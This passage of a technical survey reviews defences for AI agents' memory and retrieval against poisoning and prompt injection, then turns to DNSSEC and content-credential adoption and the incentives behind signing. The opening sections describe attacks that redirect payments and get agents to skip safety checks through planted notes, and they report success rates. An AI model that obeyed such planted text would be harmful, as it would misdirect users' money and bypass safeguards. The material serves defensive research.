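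The test probably overstates how well the vote works, because each scenario specified the true and false answers in advance, and a company's judge would not have them. The same model judged the votes and scored the final results, so a mistake could affect both. *SMSR* checked 84 of the model's verdicts against a larger Claude model, which agreed with 97.6% of them, but no person labelled any answers.

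### Lineage with live models

Ouyang and Hou also gave live models a two-session task, because their scripted comparison cannot show how often a real model would act on a poisoned summary. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside supplier's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and decided whether to make a sensitive tool call, such as sending an email.

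GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini made it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, so its runs don't test the defence. The results favour MemLineage, but the samples are too small to estimate how much it helps. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the 95% intervals for the rate of attacker's calls are 11 to 47% without MemLineage and 0 to 16% with it.

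The six pairs of banking tasks come from AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which an agent works for a user and encounters hidden instructions meant to redirect it. Each pair combined a legitimate request, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the money elsewhere. Ouyang and Hou tested the agent with its normal settings and in a second version set up to treat records returned by tools as trusted instructions.

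| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, normal agent | Attacks that succeeded, gullible agent | User's tasks completed, gullible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures alone | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| MemLineage, refuse the call | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| MemLineage, remove untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| MemLineage, substitute a trusted value | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

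Signatures alone made no difference for either agent. Refusing a dangerous call protected the money but often left the bill unpaid. Removing the untrusted text and trying again completed more tasks, but the agent kept returning to the same bad instruction, and the gate blocked 31 calls across the six pairs. Replacing the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill completed as many tasks, and the gate blocked only four calls.

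That last result depends on trusted account numbers taken from AgentDojo's own record of the correct answers, which stood in for something like a bank's verified invoice system. AgentDojo's tasks also take place within one session, so the banking runs tested the gate in front of the payment tool, not long-term memory.

A scripted comparison tested a broad rule and a more precise one on 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted text appeared together. The broad rule blocked every sensitive action whenever untrusted text was present, so it stopped all 13. The more precise rule checked the origin of each detail, such as the recipient or the amount. It allowed 9 of the actions and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied.

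In further scripted checks, harmful actions went ahead when the system failed to record an untrusted source or gave it too little weight.

### Origin labels on eight models

Louck tested direct attacks and the three disguises from the formal model: rewording, repetition by a trusted tool and planted copies. The tests used eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

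| Defence | Success of a direct attack | Average success of the three disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging entries by their content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Controls that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% |

Each 0% for the origin labels means no successes in 192 trials, with an upper confidence limit of 2.0%. Louck also reproduced four published memory attacks. The labels blocked all 1,152 attempts, while the attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent.

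The 47% for lineage only partly counts against MemLineage, because Louck wrote the lineage defence used in the test and assumed that rewording a text breaks the recorded link to its source. MemLineage's simplest setting keeps the link as long as the software recorded what the agent had retrieved. In a smaller test on three models, Louck tried a stricter lineage rule that refused any action whose source was uncertain. The success rate of attacks that used rewording fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks that used a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The rule also blocked every legitimate action with an uncertain source.

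Origin labels had a drawback too, since the agent sometimes had to interrupt the user. Louck's agent carried out every legitimate action that had enough trusted confirmation, but it asked the user to approve every action based on an outside source that nobody else had confirmed. In a separate test, Louck removed the confirmation rule, so outside information could never justify an action. Security stayed the same, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

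The attacker in these tests cannot change a label, and the gate refuses any unconfirmed value with an untrusted label, so the zeros mostly show that the software applied its rule correctly on many models. Louck ran a harder test of whether the labels survive in Mem0, a real memory system that rewrites what it stores. The labels were kept in a separate record outside Mem0's control. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 trials without the defence and in none of 96 with it. Both versions completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. This is evidence that rewriting need not destroy the labels, although the system still received the correct label when each text arrived.

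Untrusted memories still influenced the agents' answers at a high rate, since the gate guards only actions.

### A log of completed safety checks

An attacker can also make an agent skip a precaution by planting a false record that the agent has already taken it. Rahman and Kim tested this with agents that enter medical records, answer questions and make purchases. Before acting, each agent was supposed to validate a source, verify a claim or ask the user to confirm.

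They point out that signed memory would not help if the attacker controlled a plug-in with permission to write to memory, because its false notes would have valid signatures. Their defence leaves the agent's memory unsigned and uses HMACs to protect a separate log. Trusted code logs each safety check, and the agent may later skip a check only if the log shows it has already run for the same item.

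| Model | Success of reworded notes, no defence | With a filter on wording | With the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The filter, Rahman and Kim's reproduction of an earlier defence called SENTINEL, stopped the original notes but not the reworded ones. It also interfered with 33 to 50% of legitimate operations. The log never prevented an agent from skipping a check it had actually completed.

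Rahman and Kim conclude that the threat grows with a model's ability, because the two GPT models followed the planted hints more often than the smaller Llama model did. Three models from 2024 are weak evidence for such a trend. The log's protection does not depend on the trend, because ordinary software, not the model, makes the decision.

An agent could also avoid the problem by repeating every safety check. Rahman and Kim tested that option and found that it made the agent less useful, since a user who has approved a purchase may not want to approve it again. The log helps most where a check is slow, expensive or annoying.

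Developers have to connect each protected decision to the log, though, and the log can show only what the agent did. It could show that the purchasing agent in the Northgate case had checked the supplier's account, but not whether the account number was right.

### Removing a source after an attack

Once an operator discovers that a passage or its source is bad, RAGTRAP's signed records help the operator find everything else from the same source. RAGTRAP does nothing to prevent an attack.

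Kapelinski and Kreutz built 206 documents that mixed harmless Wikipedia passages with planted ones from *PoisonedRAG*. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 were harmless. Deleting passages by their recorded source removed the 618 planted ones and kept all 672 harmless ones.

This perfect score follows from the setup, because Kapelinski and Kreutz used the known labels to assign every planted passage to a single attacker and every harmless one to somebody else. Real sources often contain both kinds. If an attacker edited one Wikipedia article and the store recorded "Wikipedia" as the source, removing that source would remove every Wikipedia passage. Recording the individual editor would help, but a company that collects finished web pages may not know who edited them. If an attacker used several identities, removing one would also leave the passages planted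 under the others.

The second experiment tested whether RAGTRAP could trace suspect text to its source. When the investigator had the exact stored text, RAGTRAP identified the source of 99% of 500 poisoned passages. It missed the other five because the store contained the same words from two sources, and RAGTRAP gives no answer in such cases. When Kapelinski and Kreutz changed each suspect passage with a probability of 30%, the share RAGTRAP could trace fell to 69%. At a probability of 50%, it fell to 50%. These results are close to the 70% and 50% of passages expected to remain unchanged, since any change produces a different hash.

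Investigators can avoid most of these failures by keeping the identifier of every passage the system retrieves and reading the original from the store, because a copy taken from the model's answer may be worded differently.

Two other methods, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, use a language model to work out which passages caused a bad answer, without a record of where the passages came from. On the same 1,000 suspect passages, half of them clean, RAGForensics found 96% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. RAGOrigin found essentially all of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean ones. RAGTRAP cannot tell whether a passage is poisoned, so an operator could use one of these methods to find the first bad passage, then use RAGTRAP to find the others from the same source.

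### Time and storage

Cryptography was cheap in every test that measured it. The expensive defences were the ones that called a language model again.

| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Check one tag in *SMSR* | Less than 1 microsecond |
| Answer one question with *SMSR*'s vote | 10 model calls instead of 1 |
| Sign and save one MemLineage entry | 214 microseconds |
| Check one MemLineage entry | 82 microseconds |
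| Check and label eight retrieved MemLineage entries | 718 microseconds |
| Check one document as it enters RAGShield | About 6 milliseconds |
| Apply RAGShield's checks to one question | About 10 milliseconds |
| Sign one RAGTRAP passage | 56 microseconds |
| Trace one suspect passage with RAGTRAP | 79 microseconds |
| Make one decision with Louck's origin labels | 1.3 microseconds |

A call to a large model typically takes between a tenth of a second and a few seconds, so users would not notice any of the signature checks. *SMSR* estimates that its ten calls cost about $0.001 per question with Claude Haiku, and that running them in parallel roughly doubles the waiting time.

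RAGTRAP's signed records take up 575 bytes per passage, or 575 megabytes for a million passages. Using its source index, finding and deleting 100 passages from a store of 4.4 million took 43 microseconds, compared with 208 milliseconds for a search through the whole store. These figures come from a store held in RAM. Deleting the same passages from a production database, its backups and its caches would take longer.

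MemLineage's measurements suggest that proofs could become slow in larger stores. Producing a proof that an entry belongs to the log took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 with 256. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the depth of the hash tree, but the depth only doubled, while the time grew about as fast as the number of entries. The published measurements stop at 256 entries, but if the trend continued, one proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. Storing the intermediate hashes instead of recomputing them should fix this.

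## Measurements of how much is signed and how much is checked

The laboratory tests began with stores in which software had already signed, tagged or labelled every genuine entry. DNSSEC has never had coverage close to that. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that about 36% of internet users were behind validating resolvers in 2025, twenty years after DNSSEC's core specifications. It also reports that about 7% of delegations were secure, meaning that the parent zone held a DS record for the child. Neither percentage is the share of lookups that DNSSEC protects, because a protected lookup needs both a validating resolver and a secure delegation.

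### Testing resolvers with advertisements

APNIC has no way to inspect other companies' resolvers or to count the people behind each one. Instead, it gets ordinary web browsers to look up a name with a deliberately bad signature and sees whether the lookup fails. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) describes the test, which has run daily since 2014:

1. APNIC places online advertisements that contain a small script. Browsers display them 15 to 20 million times a day.
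2. The script asks the browser to fetch two files from APNIC's web server. Each file's address contains a domain name that APNIC uses only once, so no resolver can have the answer in its cache.
3. One name has a valid signature and the other has an invalid one.
4. APNIC reads its server logs. Only its own servers can answer for these names, so the logs show which DNSSEC records the resolver requested and which files the browser fetched.

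APNIC counts a user as validating if the user's resolver requested the DS and DNSKEY records for both names and the browser fetched only the file under the valid name. Advertisements reach some countries much more than others, so APNIC weights each country's results by how many internet users the country has.

If the browser fetched both files even though a resolver had requested the keys, APNIC records partial validation. Devices often have several resolvers configured, and when one returns SERVFAIL they query the next, so a single resolver that doesn't validate is enough for a badly signed name to resolve. The next resolver may well return the genuine address if an attacker has poisoned only one resolver's cache, but it will probably return the false one if the attacker has redirected the whole domain.

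The test provides good evidence about people who use web browsers but little about AI agents, because an agent in a data centre sends its lookups to the resolver its operator has chosen, and no advertisements appear there.

A file the browser didn't fetch is also weaker evidence than one it did, because the resolver may have withheld the address or the user may have closed the page. Requiring requests for both names' keys reduces this problem, but a partly protected user who leaves early could still be counted as fully protected.

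APNIC had more serious trouble with a similar test, which used advertisements to find out whose resolvers had learned the root's new key. According to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), signals sent to root servers suggested in March 2025 that up to 90% of reporting resolvers trusted the key. In April 2026, the advertisements found clear signs of trust for fewer than 20% of users behind validating resolvers, a result APNIC considered improbably low. When APNIC tightened the test by adding one more web address, the figure fell from 17% to 12%, but APNIC suspects that the extra address also made more browsers drop out. The basic validation test should be more reliable because it needs only one success and one failure from each browser.

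### From a quarter of users to about 40%

Validation has grown slowly, with pauses. York (2021), in *DNSSEC, DANE & RPKI Deployments Around the World*, put APNIC's worldwide figure at roughly 25 to 27% in October 2021, and York (2022) put it at 30 to 32% in June 2022. It was still about 30% in 2023. A speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (1 of 3)* (2026) gave 35.14% for the end of February 2026. The speaker called this a share of traffic, but APNIC measures users. By November 2026, resolvers protected about 40% of users from badly signed names.

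A few operators largely determine this figure. According to APNIC Labs, about 85% of users relied on their internet provider's resolvers in 2023, and the public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare accounted for about half of all validation. When a large provider turns validation on or off, millions of people gain or lose protection without doing anything themselves.

By 2025, DNSSEC validation covered about 95% of users in Iceland, 85% in Sweden and 60% in India, but only 10% in Portugal and 9% in Romania, according to *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, a set of slides by APNIC's chief scientist, Huston. Huston lists Portugal and Romania among the places where providers were turning validation off.

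Validation is much rarer when measured by resolvers instead of users. Nosyk, Korczyński and Duda (2024), in *Guardians of DNS Integrity*, scanned 3.1 billion internet addresses for open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone, and concluded that very few resolvers validate. This is compatible with APNIC's figure because one resolver may serve millions of people while another serves a single laptop.

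A third approach, counting queries that ask for DNSSEC records, gives far too high an estimate of validation. Resolvers ask for these records by setting a flag, and in October 2024 about 130,000 of the roughly 160,000 queries per second at one root server had it set. A participant in an ICANN mailing list took this as evidence of widespread validation. Another, drc (2024), replied that the flag shows only that a resolver can understand the records, and recommended APNIC's figures instead. Measurements of signed documents could have the same problem, since software that can read a content credential may never check one.

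### Counting signed names

No complete list of domain names exists, and most zone operators don't let outsiders copy their zones, so researchers have to assemble a list from whatever sources they can get. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent scan. It combined zone files, rankings of popular sites and public logs of website certificates to get 287.6 million names to test, all directly below a public ending such as .com or .co.uk.

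| Result of the scan | Zones | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No DNSSEC | 268.1 million | 93.2% |
| Validly signed | 15.8 million | 5.5% |
| Signed, but with no DS record in the parent zone | 3.1 million | 1.1% |
| Fails validation | 640,000 | 0.2% |

The signatures on the 3.1 million zones in the third row protect nobody, because resolvers treat a zone with no DS record as unsigned. More than a third of these zones belong to customers of Wix, a website builder, and Misell and colleagues think Wix may be running a trial. A survey that checked only for signatures would have counted all 3.1 million zones as successes.

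The scan probably undercounts signed names somewhat. Misell and colleagues could not get full lists of names for some of the largest country domains, including .de and .nl. They estimate that the certificate logs gave them 43% to 80% of the names in each. About 60% of .nl names already used DNSSEC in early 2023, so the scan missed many signed zones there.

This may explain part of the gap between the scan's 5.5% and APNIC's 7%. APNIC seems to have calculated its figure differently. Another participant in the ICANN workshop pointed out that the number of DS records passed 25 million in early 2026, and APNIC's figures for .com imply about 380 million domains worldwide. Dividing the first number by the second gives 6.6%. That method also counts zones whose signatures are broken.

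Both totals combine very different rates. Nearly all top-level domains have adopted DNSSEC, including about 93% of generic ones in February 2025, but most of the domains registered under them have not. In .com, signed names rose from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, which was still only 4.3% of .com names. In the 2025 scan, GoDaddy ran the DNS for 56.4 million names, and 0.2% of them had working DNSSEC. The French hosting company OVH and the former Google Domains, now part of Squarespace, both sign by default and had rates of about 44 or 45%. Together they accounted for 36% of the validly signed zones that Misell and colleagues found.

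The signing rate among publishers may matter more than the world average, because an agent's sources are not a random sample of domains. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* covers 905 domains in twelve sectors, checked in August 2026 with a tool its author built. DNSSEC was enabled for 33.8% of government domains outside the US signing mandate, 24% of universities, 10.8% of healthcare organisations and 7.2% of news outlets. The samples were small. The nine sectors that include news, healthcare and government had 596 domains in total, an average of about 66 each, so the news figure may represent only five sites. Signing a domain helps an agent reach the right server but does not sign the articles on it.

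### Signatures that fail

If 640,000 zones fail validation and 15.8 million pass, about 3.9% of the zones that resolvers expect to find signed are broken. Peter Thomassen of the DNS provider deSEC gave a lower usual rate, 1% to 2% of secure delegations, in a talk at ICANN's *DNSSEC & Security Workshop* (2026). The two figures come from different lists of domains, and Misell and colleagues also count leftover DS records at companies that don't offer DNSSEC.

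Thomassen compared this with HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for websites, by trying to connect to a million of the most visited sites in Chrome on 29 April 2026. Between 1% and 2% had a certificate problem. Many of these sites appeared to be parked domains that nobody maintains, so the figure may overstate how often maintained sites fail. Thomassen made no claim about the damage, which can be far greater when a top-level domain's DNSSEC signatures fail, because every name below it goes down too.

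Broken zones also get little traffic. At Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026, 10.36% of queries received an answer with a valid signature and 0.065% received an answer that failed validation. About one in 160 answers for signed names therefore failed, compared with about one in 26 signed zones in the 2025 scan. Operators of busy sites presumably notice and repair faults sooner.

### Combining the two halves

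In April 2026, attackers changed the name servers of eth.limo, a domain name service for cryptocurrency users, and the effect on users depended on whether their resolvers validated DNSSEC. In *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, Birge-Lee (2026) explains that validating resolvers still had the domain's genuine DS record cached. The attackers didn't have the matching private key, so these resolvers returned SERVFAIL. Resolvers that did not validate sent users to the attackers' addresses, as every resolver would have done if eth.limo had never signed its zone.

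eth.limo concluded that DNSSEC "likely reduced the blast radius" and knew of no harm to users. Some of this was luck with timing, since anyone who can change a domain's name servers may also be able to remove its DS record, and the cached copies eventually expire.

To estimate how often both halves are in place, take 100 users and 100 domain names, which make 10,000 possible pairs. If 40 of the users have validating resolvers and 7 of the names have working signatures, DNSSEC covers 40 × 7 = 280 pairs:

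$$0.40 \times 0.07 = 0.028 = 2.8\%$$

This wrongly assumes that every name is equally popular and that validating users are no more likely than others to look up signed names. A few names attract a large share of lookups, and most of them are unsigned. In 2023, APNIC Labs found google.com, amazon.com, microsoft.com and apple.com among the most requested unsigned names at Cloudflare's resolver. The signatures on thousands of parked domains also don't help a bank's customers.

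Validation and signing also tend to occur in the same places. More than half of .se names had DNSSEC in 2022, and 85% of Swedish users had validating resolvers in 2025. For a Swedish user and a .se name, the same multiplication gives at least 42%. For a Portuguese user and a .com name, it gives 0.4%, about a hundredth as much. (The years don't match exactly, so these are rough figures.)

DNSSEC validation by certificate authorities protects even people whose own resolvers don't check anything, a benefit that APNIC's user figure does not capture. These authorities issue the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, and a recent industry rule requires them to validate DNSSEC when they confirm who controls a domain. Birge-Lee, who drafted the original proposal for that rule, says this probably kept the eth.limo attackers from obtaining a certificate. Without one, they could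 not convincingly impersonate the encrypted site, even to users whose resolvers had given them the false address.

### What Cloudflare's resolver sees

A resolver's records show which names people request. Cloudflare publishes statistics from its public resolver, 1.1.1.1, which handles about 1.9 trillion queries a day. Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues explain in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights* that the resolver validates unless the client tells it not to. In February 2025, more than 80% of queries were for domains without DNSSEC, which Cloudflare labels Insecure.

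TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) gives later figures from Cloudflare. The share of queries that got a Secure answer, Cloudflare's closest measure of validated queries, was 9.90% from July to September 2026. The share had stayed near 8% for over a year, then jumped to 11.80% in August and fell back to 10.36% in September. TechnologyChecker suspects that much of the jump came from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers.

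TechnologyChecker's headline misreads a much smaller number, 0.57%, as the share of queries that DNSSEC protects. Cloudflare's statistics site, Radar, defines that measure as the share of queries where the domain uses DNSSEC and the client either used encryption or was DNSSEC-aware. The figure therefore also depends on the connection between the user's device and the resolver. Most of the other Secure answers also passed validation, but then travelled to the device over an unprotected connection.

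Even as a measure of that last stretch, 0.57% is surprisingly low. In the same quarter, 12.88% of queries were encrypted. If the people who sent them looked up signed names as often as everyone else, encryption alone would bring the figure to about 1.3%. Either people who encrypt their queries look up signed names less often, or Cloudflare applies a stricter rule than its description suggests.

APNIC gets a different result from the same resolver. It checks whether each requested name has DNSSEC, and Huston reported in 2025 that only 3% of queries were for signed names. Cloudflare's own share that spring was 7.7%. The two methods may treat some kinds of query differently, but their published descriptions don't explain a gap this large. It has a big effect on any estimate of coverage:

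| What the signing figure counts | Share signed | Coverage if 40% of users validate |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names, 2025 | 7% | 2.8% |
| Queries, by APNIC's method, 2025 | 3% | 1.2% |
| Queries, by Cloudflare's method, July to September 2026 | 9.9% | 4.0% |

APNIC Labs made the second calculation in 2023, with 30% of users validating, and got about 1%. Users of 1.1.1.1 may also differ from other people in what they look up. Still, none of these figures easily supports an estimate above a few percent of the world's lookups.

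These figures don't measure how many attacks DNSSEC stops, because attackers choose their targets and validation is most useful for answers that someone would otherwise have forged.

### Who signs images and video, and who keeps the signature

Protection can be lost at one more stage with content credentials than with DNSSEC. The creator has to sign the file, every platform that carries it has to keep the credential, and the reader's software has to check it. DNS resolvers routinely pass signatures along, but a social network usually makes its own copy of an uploaded video and may discard the credential when it does.

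The evidence for each stage is much thinner than for DNSSEC. It consists mostly of journalists' tests and individual examples from 2025, and platforms may have changed their practices since then.

The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada have begun to attach signed C2PA credentials to media they produce or verify, OpenAI adds them to generated images and videos, and in June 2025 Sony announced a system for press photographers and news editors. These examples don't show what share of each organisation's output has a credential. BBC engineers working with C2PA's format reported in September 2025 that many news organisations were keen to test it, but that fitting it into newsroom systems at scale was complex.

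PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) observed that a browser extension could now read credentials, but that practically no photos published online had any. This was a photography news site's judgement, not a count. If it was roughly right, a reader who checked every photo would have learned almost nothing from the checks.

Videos from OpenAI's Sora app were a better test of the later stages, because OpenAI said it attached credentials to every one. In October 2025 the Washington Post tested what happened to such a video on other companies' platforms. Its report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, concluded that the industry was not using the standard. The Verge reported the same month that most platforms did not label AI content from its credentials, although they could easily scan uploads for them. An Adobe director who works on the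 standard told The Verge that the industry was making meaningful progress, but the Verge reporter found that progress "all but invisible" after four years.

Even the first stage was less reliable than OpenAI's statement suggested. The LessWrong post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reports that one user checked downloaded Sora videos and found credentials only in those downloaded without the visible watermark. The user also noted that many websites remove credentials for free. One person's tests of one app can't establish how often credentials were missing, but they show why a company's announcement is poor evidence of how many of its files have them.

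Tests that look for a visible label can also underestimate how many credentials software could use. A platform might strip the credential, keep it without showing a label, or read it and display a label. A human viewer can't distinguish the first two cases, but an agent that downloads the file can check a hidden credential as easily as a displayed one. For agents, the useful measurement would be how many downloaded files still have a valid credential.

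### Web text and the software that reads it

Signing has had much less time to spread in text. C2PA's methods for web pages date only from April 2026, so a page published before then could have this kind of credential only if someone added one later. The examples from news organisations and AI companies concern images, audio and video, so they don't show how many articles are signed.

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* includes search platforms among its early examples of products and prototypes that use C2PA. Unlike a validating resolver, though, a search engine can show a credential next to an image and still index the page if the signature is missing or broken. The 2025 platform tests examined what happened to images and videos that people share, not whether a crawler, search index or agent verified a page before using it.

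The DNSSEC figures suggest that such a survey should weight pages by how often agents retrieve them, because signed pages that nobody reads would raise the total without protecting anyone. It should also test what software does with a bad signature. APNIC measured who validates by serving a name that should fail validation, and a page with a deliberately broken credential would test a search index or an agent in the same way.

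## Why operators adopt or avoid signing

The owner of a domain name does the work of signing it and loses visitors when a signature fails, but the signature protects only people whose resolvers check it. The resolver's operator, usually an internet provider, gains little from checking while most names are unsigned. Each side has a reason to wait for the other. Comparisons between countries and companies show what has persuaded some owners and operators to go first.

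### Who pays and who gains

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, described this problem a year after DNSSEC's core specifications appeared. In their model, a user *i* adopts a security technology only if

$$b_i(A) > c_i$$

where *A* is the group of adopters, *b* is the benefit to this user of belonging to it, and *c* is the user's cost. If the first few adopters would pay more than they gain, nobody starts, even when everyone would benefit from adopting together.

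A receiver who doesn't know whether a sender always signs must either accept unsigned messages, which lets forgeries through, or reject them and lose contact with every sender who hasn't adopted signing. In DNSSEC, a parent zone's signed records show which child zones sign, so a resolver can reject unsigned answers from those zones and accept them from the others. Answers from zones that don't sign can still be forged.

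The model also assumes that adoption by others never makes a technology less valuable. That is doubtful for DNSSEC, because a faulty signature cuts off exactly those users whose resolvers validate. As a rough illustration, let *v* be the share of a site's visitors with validating resolvers. Let *L* be the yearly loss the owner would expect from forged answers if the zone were unsigned, *F* the yearly loss from signing faults if every visitor's resolver validated, and *W* the yearly cost of the work. Signing then pays if

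$$v(L - F) > W$$

Signing a domain has little effect when few visitors have validating resolvers. If the domain's owner expects to lose more from signing faults than from forgeries, wider validation makes signing even less attractive. Huston thinks the operators of the most popular names see it roughly this way. Their sites already have HTTPS certificates, which make it much harder to profit from a forged address.

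*Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026), by the network security company Qrator, lists four parties that have to cooperate in practice for DNSSEC to work: the registry that runs a top-level domain such as .nl, the registrar that sells the name, the operator of the domain's servers and the operator of the resolver. When all four do their jobs, users notice nothing, because browsers have no padlock icon for DNS.

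### Discounts for signed names

Some registries reduced the cost of signing by paying registrars to do it. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* reports that the Dutch registry gave registrars €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl name. The Swedish registry had given 10 kronor, about $1.10, for each signed .se name. Both registries tested the signed names every day. At the end of 2016, 51.6% of .nl names and 46.7% of .se names had DNSSEC keys, compared with 0.7% of .com names.

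The Nordic countries make a fairer comparison, since they are similar in wealth and technical skill. *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) gives signing rates of 58% for Norway's .no and 54% for Sweden's .se, but 3% for Iceland's .is, 2% for Denmark's .dk and 1% for Finland's .fi. Norway had also offered a discount.

The most convincing evidence comes from companies that treated customers differently depending on their domain ending. The Swedish registrar Loopia completed DNSSEC automatically only for .se names, and the Dutch company KPN only for .nl names. When Chung and colleagues bought a .com name from Loopia, it signed the name but did not send the DS record to the parent zone, so the signatures gave no protection. Loopia did install a DS record when they requested one for a .com name on their own servers. It could evidently do this for .com, but it installed DS records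 by default only where it earned a discount.

A small payment per name should matter mainly to companies with a great many names, and the figures for July 2017 fit that prediction:

| Top-level domain | Signed by large operators | Signed by small operators |
|---|---|---|
| .nl, with a discount | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se, with a discount | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| .com, no discount | 0.8% | 1.0% |

An employee of the Swedish registry told CENTR, the association of European country registries, that the registry's discount for signed names was 5%, or about €0.60 a name. A registrar with 100,000 signed names would save €60,000 a year, while one with 500 would save €300.

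Other measures besides the discounts also helped adoption. *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, by the Dutch registry SIDN, calls the discounts the main driver but also describes years of work by the Dutch, Swedish and Czech registries on the DNSSEC standard, and by the Dutch and Czech registries on software for it. Norway's registry changed its contracts so that registrars could sign names without asking each owner, and paid for a two-day training course. According to slides about the Dutch scheme published by the German industry association eco, it also helped that the Dutch government put DNSSEC on its "comply or explain" list and that the server program PowerDNS began to support it.

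Signing also continued after the payments ended in at least one country. Norway offered its 10% discount for two years, with a final bonus in December 2017, and the registry's chief executive later said the share of signed names had stayed at the level it reached in the first few months. A temporary payment may be enough when most of the cost is in setup.

Growth does level off, though. SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* reported in December 2022 that the .nl rate had risen by only one or two percentage points a year for four years. Operators tended to do only what the discount required. Replacing zone signing keys earned no money, and according to van Rijswijk-Deij, large .nl operators followed official American advice on replacing them for 8% of their signed names, compared with 39% for small operators. The large operators had also signed names under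 .com, .net and .org, but about half of those had no DS record.

### What registrars do by default

Most domain owners never choose whether to sign. Bakker, writing for RIPE Labs, describes domain names in the Netherlands as a low-margin product that about 1,350 registrars sell largely on price. Buyers seldom consider security and cannot easily tell whether a registrar offers DNSSEC. About one registrar in ten signed domains by default.

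Changing the default can sharply increase signing. In March 2015 the Dutch company PCExtreme turned on DNSSEC for its customers' .com, .net and .org names, and the share that were signed rose from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. Chung and colleagues found much lower rates where customers had to ask for it. At OVH, which offered DNSSEC free on request, 25.9% of names had it, compared with 0.02% at GoDaddy, which charged $35 a year. The two companies' customers may differ in other ways, but a gap of more than a thousandfold is hard to explain without price and effort.

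Of the 20 most popular registrars in that study, only three supported DNSSEC for names on their own servers. A willing registrar may also depend on a partner to deploy it. The Dutch registrar TransIP had working DNSSEC on 99.2% of the names it registered directly, but on only 48.4% of its .se names, which it registered through another company that adopted DNSSEC later.

Evidence about operators' reasons consists mostly of individual conversations. One registrar's administrator told Chung and colleagues that customers overlooked the free DNSSEC option because it appeared beside paid extras. The administrator also said that signed lookups could take longer, and that customers wrongly believed DNSSEC would cause problems for people without it. Another registrar refused DS records for names hosted elsewhere, because an owner who pasted the wrong record could take the domain offline. SIDN's *New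 incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE* quotes Paul Vixie, who helped develop DNSSEC, as saying that many people in the industry resist it "because it means more work for them."

### Automated key updates

Automation removes some of that work. The operator of a signed zone publishes a record describing the key it wants the parent zone to recognise, and the parent's software checks that record and updates the DS record. APNIC lists .ch, .cz and .se among the registries that do this successfully, and notes that most such registries are in European economies with high rates of signing and validation.

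This doesn't show that automation caused the high rates. The .cz and .se registries also gave discounts. About half of .se names already had DNSSEC in 2017, when Chung and colleagues knew of only one registry with automated updates, .cz, so the Swedish rate reached that level without automation. APNIC doesn't give signing rates from before and after automation for any of the three.

Figures from Cloudflare, which runs DNS servers for other companies' domains, suggest that automation alone would raise DNSSEC adoption by only about one percentage point. At the end of 2016, 29,537 of the .com, .net and .org names on its servers had DNSSEC keys, but 11,626 of these had no DS record because the owner had to submit it to the registrar by hand. Even if automation had fixed all of them, the share of Cloudflare's names with working DNSSEC would have risen only from 1.1% to 1.9%. In the worldwide scan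 from 2025, adding a DS record for every signed zone that lacked one would have raised the total from 5.5% to 6.6%.

Larger gains would require more companies to sign by default, which they may do if automation makes mistakes less likely and easier to reverse. RFC 10026, a new set of technical guidelines, recommends that a parent refuse any update that would break validation, and that a new DS record have a TTL of 5 to 15 minutes so that a mistake disappears from caches quickly. Generic top-level domains cannot use automated updates until ICANN, which oversees them, approves. These include .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42% of the world's total.

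### Government and contractual mandates

Mandates work well on the organisations they cover. Huston (2023), in *To DNSSEC or Not to DNSSEC*, gives generic top-level domains and the US federal government as examples of places that require DNSSEC. By 2017, researchers had found it in 90.5% of generic top-level domains and 47% of country domains, which set their own rules. The requirement did not extend to the names registered below them, and about 99% of .com names remained unsigned. (The country registries also vary more in size and resources, so the mandate may not explain the whole difference.)

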